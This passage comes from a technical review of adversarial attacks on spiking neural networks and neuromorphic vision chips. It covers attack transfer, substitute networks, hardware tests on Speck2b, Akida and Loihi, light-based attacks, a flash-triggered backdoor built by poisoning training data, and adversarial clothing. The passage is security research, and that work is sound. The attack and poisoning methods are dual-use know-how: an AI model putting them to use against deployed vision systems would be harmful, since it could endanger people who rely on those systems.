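With 4,000 moves on binary grids, attacks computed directly on the targets succeeded on 98.5% of samples for ResNet18 and 99.2% for SpikingResformer. Computing the attacks on VGGSNN instead lowered these success rates by about 18 and 44 percentage points. Doubling the number of moves raised the transfer rates only to 90.8% and 62.7%.

Yu and colleagues say the attacks transfer better to ResNet18 than to SpikingResformer because ResNet18 is similar to VGGSNN. Both ResNet18 and VGGSNN are convolutional networks, so their early layers may respond to similar patterns, while SpikingResformer also uses attention. This explanation is plausible, but two target networks are too few to establish it.

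Transfer rates were lower on integer grids partly because the attack often failed on the source network too. The fairest comparison is between 4,000 moves on binary grids and 8,000 on integer grids, because both attacks succeeded on more than 95% of the samples at the source. The integer attack still transferred less well, at 65.9% against 81.0% for ResNet18 and 31.5% against 55.4% for SpikingResformer.

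Chance probably explains little of the transfer under the 4,000-move limit on binary grids, because Dipu and colleagues' random controls moved a larger share of the events and rarely changed a network's answer. The controls are weaker evidence against chance under the one-bin jitter limit, which allows every event to move.

The lowest rates may also include errors that the attacks didn't cause. Yu and colleagues count only correctly classified samples, but they don't specify whether the source or the target network had to classify them correctly in the transfer tests. SpikingResformer misclassified about 7% of the integer recordings without any attack, so if only the source had to be correct, such errors could account for several percentage points of its 16.4% rate.

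### Event data: different time bins

The networks in that test all used the same bins, but Dipu and colleagues provide indirect evidence about what happens when the bins differ. They attacked a small convolutional spiking network that used 160 fine bins per gesture, then gave the same altered recordings to a non-spiking classifier that used 20 summed frames. The table comes from one training run and covers 239 gestures that the spiking network had classified correctly.

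| Attack | Success on the spiking network | Changed answers from the frame classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' retiming | 100% | 2.5% |
| Retiming across any distance | 94.6% | 3.8% |
| Null (retiming within a frame) | 74.9% | 0% |
| Sparse Dynamic Attack | 40.6% | 0% |
| Yao and colleagues' attack | 64.0% | 34.7% |

Null cannot transfer to this classifier because the attack leaves the input frames unchanged. The other two retiming attacks changed the frames by about 20% of the total event count, but the classifier's answer nearly always stayed the same. Only the attack by Yao and colleagues transferred often, and it changed the frames by more than half of the event count.

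These low rates may not be due to the different bins alone, because the target also had a different architecture and no spiking neurons. The rates also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR10-DVS, unrestricted retiming of 10% of the events changed the frame classifier's prediction on 28.0% to 44.4% of the samples, depending on the source network. When Dipu and colleagues tested the same attack on the source networks, it succeeded on 79.7% to 98.9% of the samples.

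### Attacks computed on several networks

An attacker who doesn't know the target network can compute one attack against several others at once, hoping that whatever fools all of them will fool the target too. Yu and colleagues attacked six N-MNIST networks jointly by maximising their average loss. They tested the attack on the same six, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work on a network that wasn't used to compute it.

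With 300 moves on integer grids, the earlier attack on VGGSNN alone succeeded on only 11.2% of the digits, while the joint attack succeeded on 97.6%. The joint attack also raised the success rate on the small convolutional spiking network from 56.1% to 99.2%, but lowered it on ResNet18 from 99.8% to 94.5%.

A search aimed at one network can choose any moves that a joint search can, so it should do at least as well on that network. The search on VGGSNN alone must have missed effective moves. VGGSNN therefore seemed resistant on integer digit grids mostly because the attack failed to find these moves, as happens with gradient masking.

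The gradients of the other five networks may have guided the search to better moves, but this is less certain because the joint search may have used different settings. The published formula also gives each network its own set of scores for moving events. If the experiment followed it literally, the six networks did not all receive the same altered recording.

On still images, *Attacking the Spike* reports low transfer between spiking and non-spiking networks. The study tested 19 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In its tests, no attack computed on a single network was effective against both spiking and non-spiking networks.

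The paper's Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack therefore combines gradients from several networks, using several surrogate gradients for the spiking ones. It was up to 91.4% more effective than conventional white-box attacks against groups containing a spiking network and a vision transformer. The attacker needs the gradients of every network in the group, so this result also concerns known targets.

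*Attacking the Spike* leaves out event data because its attacks add fractional changes, which a grid of zeros and ones cannot represent. Its finding that attacks transfer poorly between networks therefore may not apply to event recordings, where an attacker makes fewer but larger changes.

### Networks trained by local learning rules

Another network's gradient is especially useful when the target's own training method gives a poor one. Backpropagation sends the error backward through the same weights that carried the signals forward. Local learning rules relax this requirement, which makes them candidates for training networks directly on a chip. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied three such rules:

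- Feedback alignment sends the error back layer by layer, but through fixed random weights.
- Direct feedback alignment sends the error from the output straight to each layer through fixed random weights.
- The local error method gives each layer its own loss, which it computes from a random combination of that layer's outputs.

These rules can train a network, but they give an attacker a misleading input gradient. Suppose an event reaches a hidden neuron through a weight of 0.6, and the neuron feeds a wrong class's output through a weight of 0.5. Without the surrogate term, the derivative of that output is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so adding the event helps the attacker. If feedback alignment replaces the 0.5 with a random weight of −0.2, the derivative becomes −0.12, and an attacker following it would remove the event.

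With direct feedback alignment and the local error method, the input gradient contains the true weights of only the first layer, so the attacker learns almost nothing about how the later layers use the input.

Lin and Sengupta tested this explanation on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They replaced the true weights in the backward pass with random ones, one layer after another. The one-step FGSM attack weakened as they randomized more layers, until the effect levelled off at four.

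Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack copies the target's weights into a network with the same structure, computes the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation, and applies the resulting image to the target. Both networks give the same output for every input, so the white-box version is better understood as computing the correct gradient of the target than as transfer, the term Lin and Sengupta use.

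The black-box version tests transfer because the attacker has no access to the target's weights and computes the attack on a separate substitute network with the same architecture. Here too, backpropagation through the substitute produced stronger attacks than the substitute's local learning rule.

Lin and Sengupta measured the relative loss of accuracy:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

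A fall in accuracy from 70% to 35% would be a loss of 50%. This equals the attack success rate if the samples that the network misclassified before the attack stay misclassified. The experiments allowed pixel changes of 16/255 to 96/255 on MNIST and 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and the results are averages of five runs. The paper shows the losses in graphs, without exact figures. The hybrid attack was stronger than the other two methods tested, which used gradients computed through time or from average firing rates with the target's own learning rule.

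Local learning is a weak defence, at least on still images, because an attacker who has the weights can ignore the learning rule. It also reduces accuracy. The spiking network without recurrent connections classified 74.50% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after training with backpropagation, 71.16% with feedback alignment, 68.20% with direct feedback alignment and 63.20% with the local error method. Lin and Sengupta did not test event data.

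### Building a substitute from the target's answers

An attacker who has neither the weights nor suitable training data can build a substitute by querying the target. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, tested this on still images. Their attacker starts with ten images per class, queries the target for labels, and trains a conventional network on the labelled images. The attacker then alters the images, queries the target again and retrains the substitute, using up to 102,400 queries in total. Finally, the attacker computes adversarial images on the substitute and tries them on the target.

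In the most effective version, each new query is an image pushed towards a random wrong class. On MNIST, targeted attacks computed on the resulting copy succeeded on 50.3% of the images against a conventional network and 15.4% against a spiking one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the rates were 53.7% and 21.5%. The difference was much smaller when any changed answer counted as a success, with rates of 71.2% and 69.4% on MNIST.

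Most of the spiking target's advantage came from its input encoding, which turns pixel brightness into random spikes. The same image can therefore get different labels on different queries, and the wrong labels degrade the copy's training. In a simpler version of the attack, Moshruba and Parsa queried each image five times and kept the most common label. The targeted success rate on MNIST rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as the 11.4% against the conventional target.

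The design also makes attacks more likely to succeed on the conventional target, because the copy has exactly the same architecture as that target. The "spiking" target has spiking neurons only in its last two layers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fully spiking networks differ from conventional ones.

A network that processes stored event recordings needs no random encoding and will usually give the same answer each time it processes the same recording, so the attacker would need only one query per recording. Time could be a greater obstacle if the device accepted events only in real time. In that case, 102,400 digit recordings of 300 ms would take about 8.5 hours, and the same number of six-second gestures would take about a week.

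### Bins, neurons and sensors

A direct test of the effect of bin width on transfer would be to compute an attack on a network with one bin width and try it on otherwise identical networks with other widths. Yu and colleagues varied the number of bins but computed a new attack each time, which measures vulnerability rather than transfer. Attacks that retime events are certain to lose some of their effect when bins are merged. If the source uses 10 bins and the target merges them in pairs, five of the nine boundaries between bins disappear, and moving an event by one bin across any of those five leaves the target's input unchanged. Added events would remain on an integer grid, but on a binary grid they would disappear wherever the merged cell already held an event.

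The neuron model could matter just as much. Moving two events closer together can make a leaky neuron fire but may have no effect on a neuron without leak. Yu and colleagues also attacked versions of VGGSNN with two other neuron models and succeeded on at least 96.3% of the gestures on binary grids under limits of 8,000 bins of total shift or 4,000 moves. Again, they computed a new attack for each version.

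None of these experiments computes an attack on recordings from one event camera and tries it on a network trained with another. Cameras differ in resolution, brightness threshold and noise. So an attacker who trained a substitute network on public DVS128 recordings would have to rescale the added events for a different sensor, and the target network might respond to different patterns.

These gaps limit what the transfer rates can predict about chips. A chip's copy of a network has the same architecture and nearly the same weights, so it should resemble its source more closely than ResNet18 resembles VGGSNN. But a chip such as Speck processes events without time steps, and none of these transfer tests includes that change.

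## Chip experiments: attacks run on neuromorphic hardware

Moving a trained network from a computer to a neuromorphic chip preserves its layers and connections but slightly changes its arithmetic and timing. An attack that only just fools the simulated network may therefore fail on the chip. Büchel and colleagues tested how often this happens by computing attacks in simulation and running them on Speck2b, a prototype SynSense chip with 327,000 neurons.

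### Where a chip departs from the simulation

Speck2b stores each weight in 8 bits, which allows 256 values. If a layer's weights lie between about −1 and 1, these values are about 0.008 apart. Suppose an attack adds four events that reach the same neuron through a weight of 0.251. In simulation, they raise the neuron's potential to 1.004, just above a threshold of 1, and it fires. The chip would round the weight to 0.248, so the potential would reach only 0.992 and the neuron would not fire.

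Rounding the weights hardly affects accuracy on clean data. The digit network of Büchel and colleagues classified 85.05% of the test samples correctly with full-precision weights and 85.2% with 8-bit weights, and their gesture network also kept its accuracy. But rounding can change individual predictions without changing overall accuracy, and attacked samples are more likely than most to lie close to a decision boundary.

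Büchel and colleagues consider the chip's lack of time steps a more important difference than the rounding. A simulated neuron adds up all its inputs in a time bin before comparing the total with the threshold, whereas a neuron on Speck2b updates whenever an event arrives. If inputs of +0.6, +0.6 and −0.6 fall into the same bin, the simulated neuron receives a total of 0.6 and does not fire. On the chip, the neuron fires only if both positive inputs arrive before the negative one, because its potential then reaches 1.2.

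An attack computed on a grid of time bins does not specify the order of events within a bin. Finer bins leave fewer events with an unspecified order, but an exact simulation at microsecond resolution would require an impractical amount of computation. The chip can also reorder events because it has to process them one at a time. Events that arrive close together may swap places, and neurons in later layers may then fire differently.

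Heavy event traffic can cause bigger errors because each core of the chip can process events only at a limited rate. The core holds the excess in a buffer, but loses some events when too many arrive at once. An attack that adds a dense burst may lose some of its own events, along with real events from the gesture.

Analogue chips also differ from the simulation in that no two copies are exactly alike. Many designs store each weight as the conductance of a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past voltage and current. Sorrentino and colleagues list variation between devices, random switching and gradual drift among the properties that can affect both attacks and defences. In the example with four added events, a 5% variation in the weight would put the total between 0.95 and 1.05. The same attacked recording could then make the neuron fire on one chip but not on another, and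 drift could change the result on a single chip from one month to the next.

### Attacks on single gesture recordings

Speck2b has a built-in event sensor, but the experiment bypassed it. Büchel and colleagues sent stored gesture recordings to a programmable circuit on the development board, which released each event to the chip at the right moment. They also had to simplify the gesture network for the chip by leaving out batch normalization, which introduces biases that the chip does not support.

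They computed the attacks with SpikeFool, dividing each 200 ms slice into 100 bins of 2 ms instead of the usual 20 bins of 10 ms. Shorter bins bring the simulation closer to the chip but make an attack harder to find. In simulation, SpikeFool succeeded on 93.28% of the samples with 100 bins, compared with 99.87% for the original network with 20 bins.

Büchel and colleagues ignored the few removals when they converted the attacked grids back into event lists for the chip. If the N-MNIST ratio of 28 additions per removal also held for the gestures, an attack with 900 additions would have lost about 32 removals. That is a small share, but an attack that depended on one of them could fail because of the conversion rather than the chip.

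#### What the two success rates measure

The 2022 article reports that the attacks succeeded on 88.05% of the samples on the chip and 93.28% in simulation. This looks like a loss of about five percentage points. An earlier version of the study, Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Networks for Event-Based Vision*, gives the counts behind the percentages:

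| Group | Gesture slices |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1,000 |
| Classified correctly in simulation | 833 |
| Attacked successfully in simulation, then sent to the chip | 777 |
| Of the 777, original version classified correctly by the chip | 753 |
| Of the 777, attacked version misclassified by the chip | 663 |

The attack's success rate in simulation is 777 out of 833, while the chip rate of 88.05% matches 663 out of 753. The article's comparison of the two rates is misleading because their denominators differ. The 777 samples are the ones on which the attack had already worked in simulation, not a random subset of the gesture dataset as the article says. The simulated success rate on those samples is therefore 100%, so moving to the chip lowered it by about 12 points.

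The chip misclassified 24 of the 777 original samples, and the success rate's denominator of 753 excludes them. It is unclear whether the 663 successes also exclude them. If the successes include all 24, the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one on 639 samples, or 84.9%. The success rate by the usual definition therefore lies between 84.9% and 88.05%.

An attacker starting from a new recording has a somewhat lower chance of fooling the chip, because the attack must first succeed in simulation. Of the 833 samples that the simulated network classified correctly, at most 663 (about 80%) led to an attack that fooled the chip.

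#### Why some attacks failed

Moving from simulation to the chip changed the result much more often for attacked samples than for clean ones. The chip misclassified 3.1% of the 777 clean samples, all of which the simulated network had classified correctly. It correctly classified 14.7% of the attacked samples, all of which the simulated network had misclassified. The likely reason is that SpikeFool stops as soon as the simulated network makes a mistake, which leaves the attacked sample close to the decision boundary. One dropped or reordered event may then be enough to restore the correct classification.

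An attacker could continue the attack until the wrong class leads by several output spikes. This would take more events but should make the attack less sensitive to small differences between the simulation and the chip. The 2025 attack by Raptis and Stratigopoulos includes such a margin in its loss, but Büchel and colleagues did not try one on Speck2b.

They suggest three causes for the failures: rounded weights, dropped events and information lost in the conversion from grid to event list. The experiment does not separate these causes, but two more simulations could do so with little extra work, one with 8-bit weights and one without the removals. If an attack still worked in both but failed on the chip, timing or dropped events would be the more likely cause.

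Successful attacks on the chip added a median of 903 events, a median increase of 9.3% per sample. A minority needed far more. The experiment did not include a control that added the same number of random events, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from choosing which events to add. Büchel and colleagues believe their network is robust to scattered noise. If so, adding this many random events would probably have little effect.

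The published code, *SPAA* by jubueche, includes the chip experiment, so other researchers can repeat it on Speck2b or a related development kit. The instructions require a version of the chip's software with a reset function, presumably to empty the neurons between samples. Otherwise, neurons without leak would carry their potential over from one gesture to the next, as they would in a device that runs continuously without resets.

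### Patches on Speck2b

Büchel and colleagues also ran their adversarial patches on the chip. The table shows how often each patch produced its target answer, ordered from the largest gain on the chip to the largest loss. The last column gives the results for random patches of the same size.

| Target class | Computed patch, simulation | Computed patch, chip | Change in points | Random patch, chip |
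|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand wave | 89.8% | 94.1% | +4.3 | 72.2% |
| Hand clap | 90.3% | 94.0% | +3.7 | 43% |
| Air drums | 79.1% | 82.7% | +3.6 | 0% |
| Other gesture | 64.7% | 66.8% | +2.1 | 17.7% |
| Air guitar | 92.3% | 87.3% | −5.0 | 0% |
| Right hand clockwise | 87.3% | 81.3% | −6.0 | 0% |
| Left hand counter-clockwise | 51.5% | 43.8% | −7.7 | 2.4% |
| Right-hand wave | 99.0% | 89.0% | −10.0 | 76.8% |
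| Left hand clockwise | 49.7% | 35.9% | −13.8 | 9.0% |
| Right hand counter-clockwise | 79.7% | 65.1% | −14.6 | 0% |
| Arm roll | 63.6% | 5.0% | −58.6 | 0% |

The average success rate was 77% in simulation and 68% on the chip. The arm-roll patch accounts for more than half of this gap, and without it the averages would be 78% and 74%. The computed patches begin with a dense burst of events, and the chip failed to process some of them. People roll their arms and clap their hands in the same central part of the picture, so the missing events made the two gestures harder for the network to distinguish.

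Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the four arm circles. Their average fell from 67% to 57%, while the average for the other six targets stayed at 86%. Büchel and colleagues attribute the general decline to rounded weights, but it isn't obvious why rounding would affect the circles so much more than other gestures. Changes in timing are a more natural explanation, because circles in opposite directions differ only in the order of their events. Dropped events could have the same effect, and the experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

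The patches worked well on the chip only with bins of 0.5 ms, a quarter of the width used in the SpikeFool test. This supports the view that the chip's lack of time steps seriously hinders attacks computed on a grid.

Random patches succeeded about as often on the chip (20% on average) as in simulation (19%), but the results for individual targets changed more. The random patch for "hand clap" rose from 18.8% in simulation to 43% on the chip, while the one for "air guitar" fell from 12.6% to zero. A large number of events in the middle of the picture may push this chip towards "hand clap" whatever their pattern, which would also fit the failure of the arm-roll patch. Computed patches still succeeded more often than random ones for all 11 targets.

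Büchel and colleagues suggest limiting the number of events in a patch so that the chip can process all of them. An attacker who accepts any wrong answer might prefer to overload the chip, which may then also lose events from the real gesture. The published success rates don't show whether this works, because they count only attacks that produce the attacker's chosen answer.

Some attacks tested in simulation would put more load on the chip than SpikeFool does. The attack by Yao and colleagues added about 41% more events to a gesture recording, compared with 9.3% for SpikeFool in the Speck2b test. A high success rate in simulation therefore does not guarantee a similar rate on the chip, especially if the added events come in bursts.

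### SpiNNaker and Loihi

In *Resiliency of SNN on Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Paudel, Itani and Tragoudas tested attacks on SpiNNaker, a digital machine that neuroscientists use for large simulations of neurons. Their attacks changed only a few pixels of the input and did not need the network's weights. They concluded that spiking networks are not inherently robust against many attacks of this kind, and proposed a defence.

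Paudel and colleagues tested the networks and the attacks both in software simulators and on SpiNNaker. The focus on pixels suggests that the inputs were still images rather than event recordings, but the abstract does not name the dataset. It also gives no success rates, so it does not show how much the attacks weakened on the chip. SpiNNaker is a milder test than Speck2b because its many small general-purpose processors run the neuron model as a program, usually in fixed time steps, much as an ordinary simulator does.

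*Adversarial vulnerability of neuromorphic processors demonstrated on Loihi chip*, by Raptis and Stratigopoulos, reports an attack on a network on Intel's Loihi chip, judging by its title. The paper is cited in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, and its venue is the IEEE International Conference on Artificial Intelligence Circuits and Systems (AICAS) of September 2026. A search found only the title and venue, which don't show whether the inputs were event recordings or how often the attacks succeeded. The two researchers used event data in their earlier work, so they may well have done so again. They have separately estimated extra energy use on Loihi, but they list measuring it directly on the chip as future work.

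Loihi should be an easier target than Speck2b for an attack computed on a grid, because its neurons share a common time step. If one time bin corresponds to one step on the chip, the attacker can deliver the altered grid exactly as simulated, without choosing microsecond timestamps or the order of events within a bin. Limited numerical precision would then be the main remaining difference between the chip and the simulation. High success rates on Loihi would therefore not imply similar rates on a chip without time steps.

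### Akida

The Akida AKD1000 is a commercial digital chip from BrainChip with 80 processing units. Kaczmarek (2026) used it in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* to test whether defences against attacks increase a spiking network's energy use.

The inputs came from a dataset that imitates the telemetry of a lunar rover, including motion-sensor readings and camera images, rather than from event recordings. The network had to detect anomalies such as mechanical failures. The undefended network had 4-bit weights and used rate coding, in which a stronger signal produces more frequent spikes. If the weights ranged from −1 to 1, neighbouring values would be about 0.13 apart, so rounding could weaken an attack computed with full-precision weights much more than it would on Speck2b.

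Kaczmarek tested two attacks. PGD changed the input current by up to 0.1 on a normalized scale in ten steps, and temporal jitter delayed the input spikes by random amounts of up to 3 ms. An attack succeeded if it made the network classify an anomaly as normal. Each row of the table adds one defence to those above it.

| Network | PGD success | Jitter success | Energy per classification |
|---|---|---|---|
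| No defence | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 µJ |
| Input coded as probabilities of several spike patterns | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 µJ |
| Thresholds that rise after each spike | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 µJ |
| Slower learning for connections with unstable weights | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 µJ |

Kaczmarek measured energy use on the chip by reading its power sensors 1,000 times per second. The fully defended network used 6.4% less energy than the undefended one because it produced fewer spikes. It is less clear whether the attack success rates were also measured on the chip. The paper describes the whole study as an evaluation on physical hardware, but it explicitly says only that the energy and latency figures were measured on the chip. It also doesn't compare the success rates with those from a simulation, so the results don't show how well attacks transfer between simulation and hardware.

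Random jitter of at most 1 ms was enough for a success rate of 58.2%. This is surprising for a network with rate coding, because a delay of a few milliseconds should barely change how many spikes arrive. In the experiments by Dipu and colleagues, random shifts were far longer but affected only 10% of the events, and they changed the networks' answers on at most 2.21% of the gestures. One possible explanation is that the Akida network used such short input windows that even a small delay pushed many spikes out of them.

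Ten PGD steps of 0.01 can't move a value by more than 0.1, but success rose from 82.1% to 93.5% when Kaczmarek raised the limit from 0.1 to 0.15 and left the steps unchanged. This can happen if the attack adds random noise to the input before the first step, as many versions of PGD do. Part of the increase would then come from stronger noise rather than better use of the gradient. Some of the successes may also be ordinary errors, because the definition of success does not clearly exclude anomalies that the network missed without an attack.

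Even if all the success rates come from the chip, they are of little relevance to event cameras. PGD changed a continuous input current, whereas an event camera's recording consists of discrete events. The random delays are more like a change that could occur in an event stream, but an attacker would choose which events to delay.

### Analogue chips and retiming attacks

The available results on analogue hardware come from models of that hardware. *Design of secure and robust cognitive system for malware detection* (2022) describes attacks on a model of a neuromorphic architecture with resistive memory. The attacks changed still images of MNIST digits, and the tests covered several distributions of conductance. The model remained vulnerable to an attack it had not encountered in training. Büchel and colleagues mention a similar study by Cherupally and colleagues, who obtained a noise model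 of a resistive-memory array and used it to simulate attacks on conventional networks.

A limited literature search found no test of an attack on a fabricated analogue chip, although one may well exist. Variation between chips would make it harder to transfer an attack computed for one exact set of weights. But an attacker could prepare for this by averaging the gradient over many simulated copies of the network with slightly different weights, as attackers already do against randomised defences. The attack would probably need more events and would have to allow for both drift and differences between new chips.

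The search also found no test of a retiming attack on a chip. Yu and colleagues tested simulated networks on event datasets, and the jitter test on Akida used random delays. A retiming attack on Speck2b would need a different conversion from grid to event list than the one Büchel and colleagues used. Their method ignores removals, so it would leave every moved event at its old time and add a copy at the new one. The attacker would have to edit the timestamps in the original list instead.

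Retiming events would not increase their total number, so it would overload the chip only if it crowded too many of them together. However, the neurons on Speck2b have no leak, and they subtract the threshold from their potential after each spike instead of resetting it to zero, so timing matters only when a neuron also receives negative inputs. This may make retiming less effective on Speck2b than on the leaky networks that such attacks usually target.

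### How much the chip results prove

Büchel and colleagues conclude that their attack is resilient to the "small but non-trivial mismatch" between the simulated network and the chip. This conclusion is justified for Speck2b. The chip classified 753 of the 777 original recordings correctly but misclassified 663 of the attacked versions, so hardware errors alone can't explain the misclassifications. The patches are separate evidence, because the researchers computed them without knowing the test recordings and compared them with random patches.

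There is much less evidence about neuromorphic hardware in general. Only the Speck2b study combines event recordings, attacks on a physical chip and detailed success rates. It used one gesture dataset and a small network that classified about 83% of the selected slices correctly in simulation. Some of the researchers worked for SynSense, the chip's manufacturer, and disclosed this as a possible conflict of interest. This is not a strong reason to doubt the result, because a manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate how easily attackers can fool its own chip. A replication by another group would still be useful, preferably with a larger and more accurate network.

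Other digital chips are probably vulnerable too. A chip is useful only if it produces nearly the same outputs as the network trained in simulation, and this similarity also allows attacks to transfer. Most attacks worked even on Speck2b, where transfer is relatively difficult because the chip has no time steps. The success rate on another chip is much harder to predict, because it would depend on the network, on how far past the decision boundary the attack goes, and on whether the chip can process all the added events.

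The recorded inputs are a bigger limitation than the small number of chips. In the Speck2b test, the attacker could edit the event list before the development board sent it to the processor. A finished device that uses the chip's built-in sensor would not need this external connection. Because the sensor and processor are on the same chip, an attacker would find it difficult to insert events between them and would probably have to change what the sensor sees.

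## Physical experiments: light and objects in front of the camera

An attacker in front of a camera can only change the light that reaches the lens, and the sensor's circuits then determine which events appear. A perturbation that works in a data file may therefore be impossible to produce in a real scene.

### What one flash produces

Suppose a pixel with a threshold of 0.2 is pointed at a wall with a brightness of 100, in arbitrary units, and a lamp raises this to 400. The logarithm of the brightness rises by ln 4, or about 1.39, so the pixel sends six positive events, then nothing more while the lamp stays on. When the lamp goes off, the brightness returns to 100 and the pixel sends six negative events.

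An attacker therefore can't get many positive events from a pixel without getting negative ones too. Twenty positive events in a row would require the brightness to rise 55-fold.

A real pixel may send fewer events than this calculation suggests. After each event it stays inactive for a short dead time, and its circuit can't follow very fast changes. If the brightness finishes rising during the dead time, the pixel may send one event instead of six. Many cameras let the user adjust the dead time and the thresholds, and an attacker may not know the settings.

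The same lamp has less effect in a brighter room. If the wall already has a brightness of 10,000, adding 300 raises it by 3%, which is too little to trigger even one event. The lamp would have to be 100 times as strong to produce the original six events.

Light also reaches many pixels at once. If a flash makes each of the DVS128's 16,384 pixels send one positive and one negative event, it adds 32,768 events. That is more than three times the number in a typical 200 ms gesture slice, and over 160 times the 200 changes that SpikeFool typically needed in simulation.

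A narrow beam reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a lens scatters bright light and reflects it internally, causing flare. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (Han, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that this flare creates large, structured patterns of events. Filters designed for random noise or regular flicker fail to remove these patterns, so flare may help an attacker get past a filter. But the attacker can't easily control which pixels the flare affects.

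In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that a fixed light source in the camera's view could produce their universal mask, but they don't test this with a real light. A steady light would produce events only when it came on. A flickering light could repeat them, but matching the mask's separate timing for each pixel would be difficult. The mask also deletes some existing events, which a lamp can't do selectively.

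### Suppressing events with light

Light can prevent events, but only crudely. Suppose a moving hand doubles the brightness at a pixel from 100 to 200, which normally produces three positive events. If a steady lamp adds 900 to both values, the brightness rises only from 1,000 to 1,100, and the pixel sends no events.

Han and colleagues derive the general rule. Write I_b for the light from the scene and I_f for the added light. The sensor responds to changes in the logarithm of their sum:

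d/dt log(I_b + I_f) = w · d/dt log I_b + (1 − w) · d/dt log I_f

where w = I_b / (I_b + I_f). When the lamp is steady, the second term is zero and the scene's contribution shrinks by the factor w. In the example, w is 0.1 before the hand moves. An attacker who switches the lamp on before the gesture begins could suppress many of the gesture's events without adding any during it.

The lamp weakens every change in the area it covers, so it can't remove one chosen event and leave its neighbours. Retiming events physically would be harder still, because reproducing the attack by Yu and colleagues would require the attacker to suppress thousands of events and recreate each one at the same pixel at a different time.

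Han and colleagues also trained a network to remove flare. They tested it on 150 pairs of real recordings, each made by filming a scene with and without a filter that causes flare. A defender might use such a network against light attacks, but the network would have to estimate the events that the light suppressed. The researchers did not test their network against an attacker.

### Light pulses

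*Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?*, published by the optics society SPIE in October 2025, is the work that most directly addresses light attacks on spiking networks. It describes specially designed light pulses that disrupt the timing of an event sensor's output. According to the abstract, the pulses are undetectable and achieve "high success rates".

The abstract does not give the success rate, light source, camera or dataset. It describes the attacks as physical without specifying whether the researchers shone real pulses at a sensor or added simulated ones to recordings. An invisible pulse is possible in principle, because silicon sensors also respond to near-infrared light unless a filter blocks it. Without these details, the abstract is weak evidence that light can fool a spiking network that nobody has tampered with.

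### A flash that triggers a planted behaviour

There is much better evidence that a spiking network can recognise a light signal it has learned in training. *Flashy Backdoor* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2024) uses this to build a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker adds flashes to about one training recording for every ten clean ones and changes the labels of the altered recordings to a chosen gesture. The network learns to classify ordinary recordings normally but to output the chosen gesture when the input contains the flashes.

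The researchers added the training flashes digitally by dividing each gesture recording into 16 frames and filling every pixel in selected frames. They left an unaltered frame between flashes because a real lamp has to turn off before it can produce the same events again.

They then tested the trigger with real light. They filmed four people with a Metavision EVK3-HD camera, cropped the recordings and reduced them to 128 by 128 pixels to match the training data. This produced 89 clean recordings and 78 in which they flashed a household flashlight or a red laser pointer at the camera. They used none of these recordings for training.

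Networks trained on three flashes containing both positive and negative events performed best, giving the attacker's answer for an average of 97.86% of the recordings with real flashes. The average and spread of the three training runs are consistent with two networks at 100% and one at 93.6%. With only one flash in training, the average was 31.96%, and results varied widely between runs. Networks trained on flashes of a single polarity averaged between 38% and 66%, probably because a real flash usually produced both polarities within a frame.

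The trigger therefore still worked when the camera changed and when real light replaced the digital trigger. But a flash covering the whole picture is a very simple signal, so this doesn't show that a finely timed pattern would work too.

#### The effect on a clean network

The attack requires poisoned training data, so its success rate doesn't measure how easily light can fool an ordinary network. The control experiment, which used a network without the backdoor, is more relevant. That network correctly classified 76.40% of the clean recordings and 61.53% of those with flashes. It gave the attacker's chosen answer for only 8.97% of the recordings with flashes, about the rate expected from random guessing among 11 gestures.

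The flashes may have caused the 15-point fall in accuracy, but the two groups contained different performances of the gestures, and with so few recordings the difference is only about twice its standard error. If the flashes caused the whole fall, they made the network misclassify roughly a fifth of the gestures it would otherwise have recognised. Riaño and colleagues did not try to optimise a flash pattern against this clean network, and an optimised pattern might have worked better.

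#### Timing and detection

In the digital tests, the backdoor's success depended on when the flashes occurred. Two full-frame flashes at the start of a recording triggered it in 98.84% of cases, while six consecutive flashes at the end triggered it in only 24.65%. When flashed frames alternated with clean ones, five flashes at the end triggered it every time. An attacker using a real light might still need to know roughly when the network starts processing a gesture.

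Riaño and colleagues describe their triggers as highly stealthy because standard measures of image similarity barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with a flash that activates the whole picture. They found that such a flash is easy to detect from a frame's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are, but considered it impractical to check every frame of a large dataset. This objection seems weak, because a program could check the frames automatically.

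A defender can also try to remove the backdoor by deleting 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer and briefly retraining the network on clean recordings. For three alternating digital flashes on the gesture data, this reduced the trigger's success rate from 90.28% to 8.45%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR10-DVS, the trigger still worked 92.30% of the time.

Later work includes backdoors that exist only in data files. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), the attacker changes the timestamps of events in some training recordings but keeps the correct labels, so checking the labels can't reveal the attack. A flashlight couldn't rearrange existing events this way.

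### Clothing that hides a pedestrian

An object can fool a network that has no backdoor, at least when the network isn't spiking. In *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) designed black-and-white clothing that makes a detector miss the person wearing it. They attacked RVT-B, a recurrent vision transformer trained on event recordings of traffic.

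The method computes a gradient all the way from the detector's answer back to the clothing:

1. A small network generates a pattern of black and white squares.
2. A renderer puts the pattern on a moving 3D model of a person and produces a video.
3. A simulator converts changes in log brightness between video frames into events.
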